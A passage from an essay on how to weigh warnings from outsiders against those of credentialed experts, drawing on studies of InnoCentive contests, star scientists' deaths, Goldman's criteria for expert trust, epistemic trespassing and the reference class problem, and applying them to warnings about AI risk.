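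Two replies appeared the next year. Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist who studies creativity, defended the effect in a note, *Is the Marginality Effect All That Marginal?* Roger Handberg's response addressed how to measure marginality, and later researchers cite it for the idea of measuring it by a scientist's own sense of distance from a problem. So scholars studying one small, well-documented specialty disagreed about whether outsiders had an advantage in it, partly because they disagreed about what an outsider was.

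The result is clearer in the contest that Jeppesen and Lakhani studied on the website InnoCentive. They asked solvers to rate each problem from 1 (inside their field) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it). Each further point raised the odds of winning by 3.3 percent, but this effect was significant only at the 10 percent level and weakened further when they left out people who had worked in teams. Being a woman, their proxy for distance from the scientific establishment, raised the probability of winning by 23.4 percent, and this result had much stronger statistical support.

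The second effect is based on very few people. In the sample used for the calculation, 7 of 32 women won (22 percent), compared with 32 of 288 men (11 percent). The gap was much smaller among all 993 people who submitted a solution, of whom 9 of 113 women (8 percent) and 50 of 880 men (6 percent) won. Women who opened a problem were also less likely than men to submit anything. Jeppesen and Lakhani point out that the women who entered may have been better scientists, or more certain of their answers, than the average man who entered.

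The distance from the field was also modest. The average rating was 2.9, between the inside of the solver's field and its boundary, but somewhat nearer the boundary. Jeppesen and Lakhani expect the advantage to disappear at greater distances, because people who thought their knowledge irrelevant probably never took part. In one of their examples, a firm's toxicologists could not explain a pathology they had observed, and a protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods routine in her field. She was an outsider to toxicology but had a doctorate in a neighbouring science, much like Rowland or Patterson.

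In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happens to a field when a leading figure dies. The title comes from Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, used the wording of papers to map the small subfields in which each had worked, and compared these with similar subfields whose leading scientist had survived.

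According to a 2018 draft by Azoulay and colleagues, after a scientist died, the number of papers by the scientist's collaborators fell by about 21 percent, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Most of the increase came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. Their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

The stars had not kept the newcomers out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on federal grant review panels and only three edited journals. The increase came mostly in subfields that had lost an especially eminent scientist, which suggests that outsiders hesitate to challenge such a person. It was somewhat smaller where the star's collaborators held influential positions, though those differences were not always statistically significant.

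These newcomers were outsiders only by field. Most of them presumably had doctorates, university posts and the usual grants, so the study can't support a case for people who lack all of these. The newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions with more recent ideas, but they didn't overturn its accepted views. They published no more in total than before, because they gave up other work to do this.

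### Why the findings carry over only in part

A firm that posts a problem on a website needs only one good answer and can discard the rest. The 166 problems drew about ten submissions each, and roughly one submission in 22 won a prize. Inviting outsiders would make sense for a firm even if their average answer were worse than a specialist's, as long as a few of their answers were much better. A government that hears 22 warnings has no solution criteria to check them against. If only one warning is right and the government acts on all of them, it makes 21 mistakes. It therefore has to care about the quality of the typical warning, and studies of discovery provide very little evidence about that.

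The firms had also chosen problems that their own scientists had failed to solve, which gave outsiders an unusually good chance of solving them. But warnings reach the public whether or not specialists could easily have answered the question themselves.

Citations are also a poor measure of whether a claim is true. A paper that opens a productive line of research will attract many citations even if its main claim later turns out to be wrong, whereas a warning has to be right about the harm.

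*Sources of Scientific Innovation*, a commentary on a later article by Simonton, divides innovations into at least four types and reports that the innovators' biographies differ distinctly by type. One type, controversial innovations, includes Ignaz Semmelweis's theory that doctors were infecting women in childbirth, which was a warning as well as a discovery. But if the traits that predict a new Darwin do not predict a new Semmelweis, we have little reason to expect the traits of InnoCentive's winners to predict who will be right about artificial intelligence.

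The finding that newcomers avoid a subfield while an eminent scientist dominates it probably does apply to research on technological risk, such as the research on lead that Kehoe dominated. If so, the absence of published objections is weaker evidence that the dominant scientist is right. This is a reason to look harder at what the specialists have tested, but it doesn't make their critics right.

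Outsiders can also state part of a warning in a form that others can check, as they would a contest entry. Once balloon measurements had confirmed Rowland and Molina's prediction about CFCs, it no longer mattered much that neither man had previously worked on the atmosphere.

### Should we ignore the person?

Someone may object that a warner's degrees and employer are irrelevant because an argument is sound or unsound whoever makes it, and that asking about them attacks the person instead of answering the argument.

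Outsider status should not matter to a reader who can fully assess the argument. Suppose a chemist has checked every reaction rate in the 1974 paper and repeated the calculation. Learning that Rowland came from another field should not change her opinion, because his background is only indirect evidence of whether the calculation is right, and she has checked it directly.

Few people are in that position. *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy* (Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo, 2016), co-written by Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists, gives an example. It describes the main website where physicists post papers before journals review them. Each month, the moderators divert about 30 of some 3,500 physics papers to a category called "general physics", which physicists know they can ignore. The website doesn't say so, and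 the papers look like any others, so a politician who downloaded one could not tell by reading it that physicists don't take it seriously.

Physicists also judge papers by who wrote them. Collins and colleagues list the reasons that gravitational wave scientists gave for ignoring a published paper that questioned the basis of their work. The scientists said that they had never heard of the journal or the author, that the author had little record of accomplishment, and that the style seemed wrong. They could have assessed the argument, but decided it wasn't worth their time. Judging papers this way saves a great deal of effort, but it leads to mistakes. For a long time physicists treated work on the foundations of quantum theory as not quite respectable, and journals wrongly dismissed some of David Bohm's work on the subject.

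The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered what a novice can do when two experts disagree, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He identified five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts present against each other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- appraisals by people who judge expertise, including credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- track records

The novice can't follow the technical arguments but can sometimes judge a debate indirectly, by noticing whether one expert has answers to the other's objections. Kendall's two weeks of cross-examination gave the public this sort of evidence. Goldman was cautious about such evidence, since a quick, confident manner may show only practice at debating.

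He was also cautious about treating the number of people who agree as evidence. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he says, each of them would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' theorem is then 1, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Agreement counts only to the extent that the others would have noticed a mistake. A petition signed by a thousand people at AI laboratories may therefore count as a thousand opinions or as not many more than one, depending on how the signers arrived at their views.

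Goldman considered track records perhaps the best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. A layman can't calculate when the next eclipse will come, but he can see whether it comes on the predicted day. Track records help least with warnings about events that have never happened. A forecaster can build a record on smaller predictions, as critics of Yudkowsky have pointed out, but being right about chess programs or company revenues is only loosely related to being right about extinction.

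People can also misuse credentials. Oreskes recalls a reporter telling her that his editor wouldn't mind if he quoted a Harvard professor who turned out to be wrong, but would have questions if the professor were from the University of Oklahoma. The reporter was using the credential to protect himself from blame.

Collins and the sociologist Robert Evans object to judging expertise by certificates. In a 2002 article they used the term "problem of extension" for the question of who should count as an expert. They argued that some people without scientific training, such as farmers who know their land, have real expertise that officials should use. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) they distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a specialty, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it competently without being able to do it. People acquire interactional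 expertise by talking with specialists over a long time.

Collins tested this on himself by answering the same written questions as a gravitational wave physicist. Most of the physicists who judged the answers could not tell which of the two was the sociologist. The distinction helps classify people like Daniel Ford, who could question reactor engineers effectively though he could not have designed a cooling system. It is less useful to a novice, because if most physicists couldn't tell a fluent sociologist from a physicist on paper, a newspaper reader can't be expected to.

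### Experts outside their field

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne considers experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack competence, such as Linus Pauling, a chemist who claimed that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne argues that such people often lack the relevant evidence, the skill to interpret it, or both, and that without that skill they may not notice their mistakes. He concludes that they should usually be much less confident.

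Ballantyne's caution about trespassers fits Frederick Seitz on the climate very well, but it also applies to Rowland, who called himself an interloper, on ozone. One could therefore reply that trespassers are sometimes right and that science needs them, as the work on subfields after a star scientist's death suggests. Ballantyne can largely accept this, because he recognises that many important questions belong to several fields at once and asks trespassers for modesty rather than silence. Rowland showed some modesty when he took his results to Harold Johnston, whereas Seitz and his colleagues took their report on the sun to the White House.

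A better reply is that deferring to a field's insiders assumes that they are competent and that we know where the field's boundaries are. In the dispute over lead, nearly all the insiders depended on the industry for money. In the dispute over assemblers, Smalley and Drexler each accused the other of trespassing. With AI, it is unclear whether a machine learning researcher who dismisses the danger is speaking within their own field or trespassing on AI safety, and a safety researcher who predicts the effects of a virus made by a machine is certainly making claims about biology. The charge of trespassing is still useful because it prompts us to ask which skill each step of an argument needs and whether the speaker has it, which is more informative than recording a single field for each speaker.

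### Hájek on the reference class

A reader who knows which dimensions matter still has to combine them. In the nineteenth century the logician John Venn imagined that nine out of ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with consumption benefit from it. A consumptive Englishman belongs to both groups, so a doctor would advise him differently depending on which figure he used, even though both are correct.

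Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that this difficulty affects the main accounts of probability, or at least those that offer any guidance. Many philosophers had thought it affected only people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek responds by treating conditional probabilities as basic. On this view, the man has no single probability of benefiting, only a probability given that he is English, given that he is consumptive, or given both, and these can differ without contradiction.

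By the same reasoning, it may be true both that people without doctorates are usually wrong, as the critic says, and that people without official posts are usually right, as the supporter says. These are conditional probabilities, and neither is the probability that a particular warning is true. Hájek's proposal removes the apparent contradiction, but he acknowledges that it doesn't settle which probability to act on.

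The traditional advice is to use the narrowest class that still has enough cases. For the consumptive Englishman, the doctor would look for records of other consumptive Englishmen in Madeira. Narrow classes of warnings have very few cases. Of the eleven in the combined table, only Carson, Wagner and Joy were outsiders on both credentials and field. Carson was right, Wagner was wrong, and Joy's forecast can't be tested yet. Requiring them to be outsiders on all five dimensions leaves Carson and Joy. A class narrow enough to describe an AI researcher who resigns and predicts extinction contains no settled cases, so anyone who wants to put a probability on his warning has to go back to Bayes' rule and estimate how likely he would have been to say the same thing if there were no danger.
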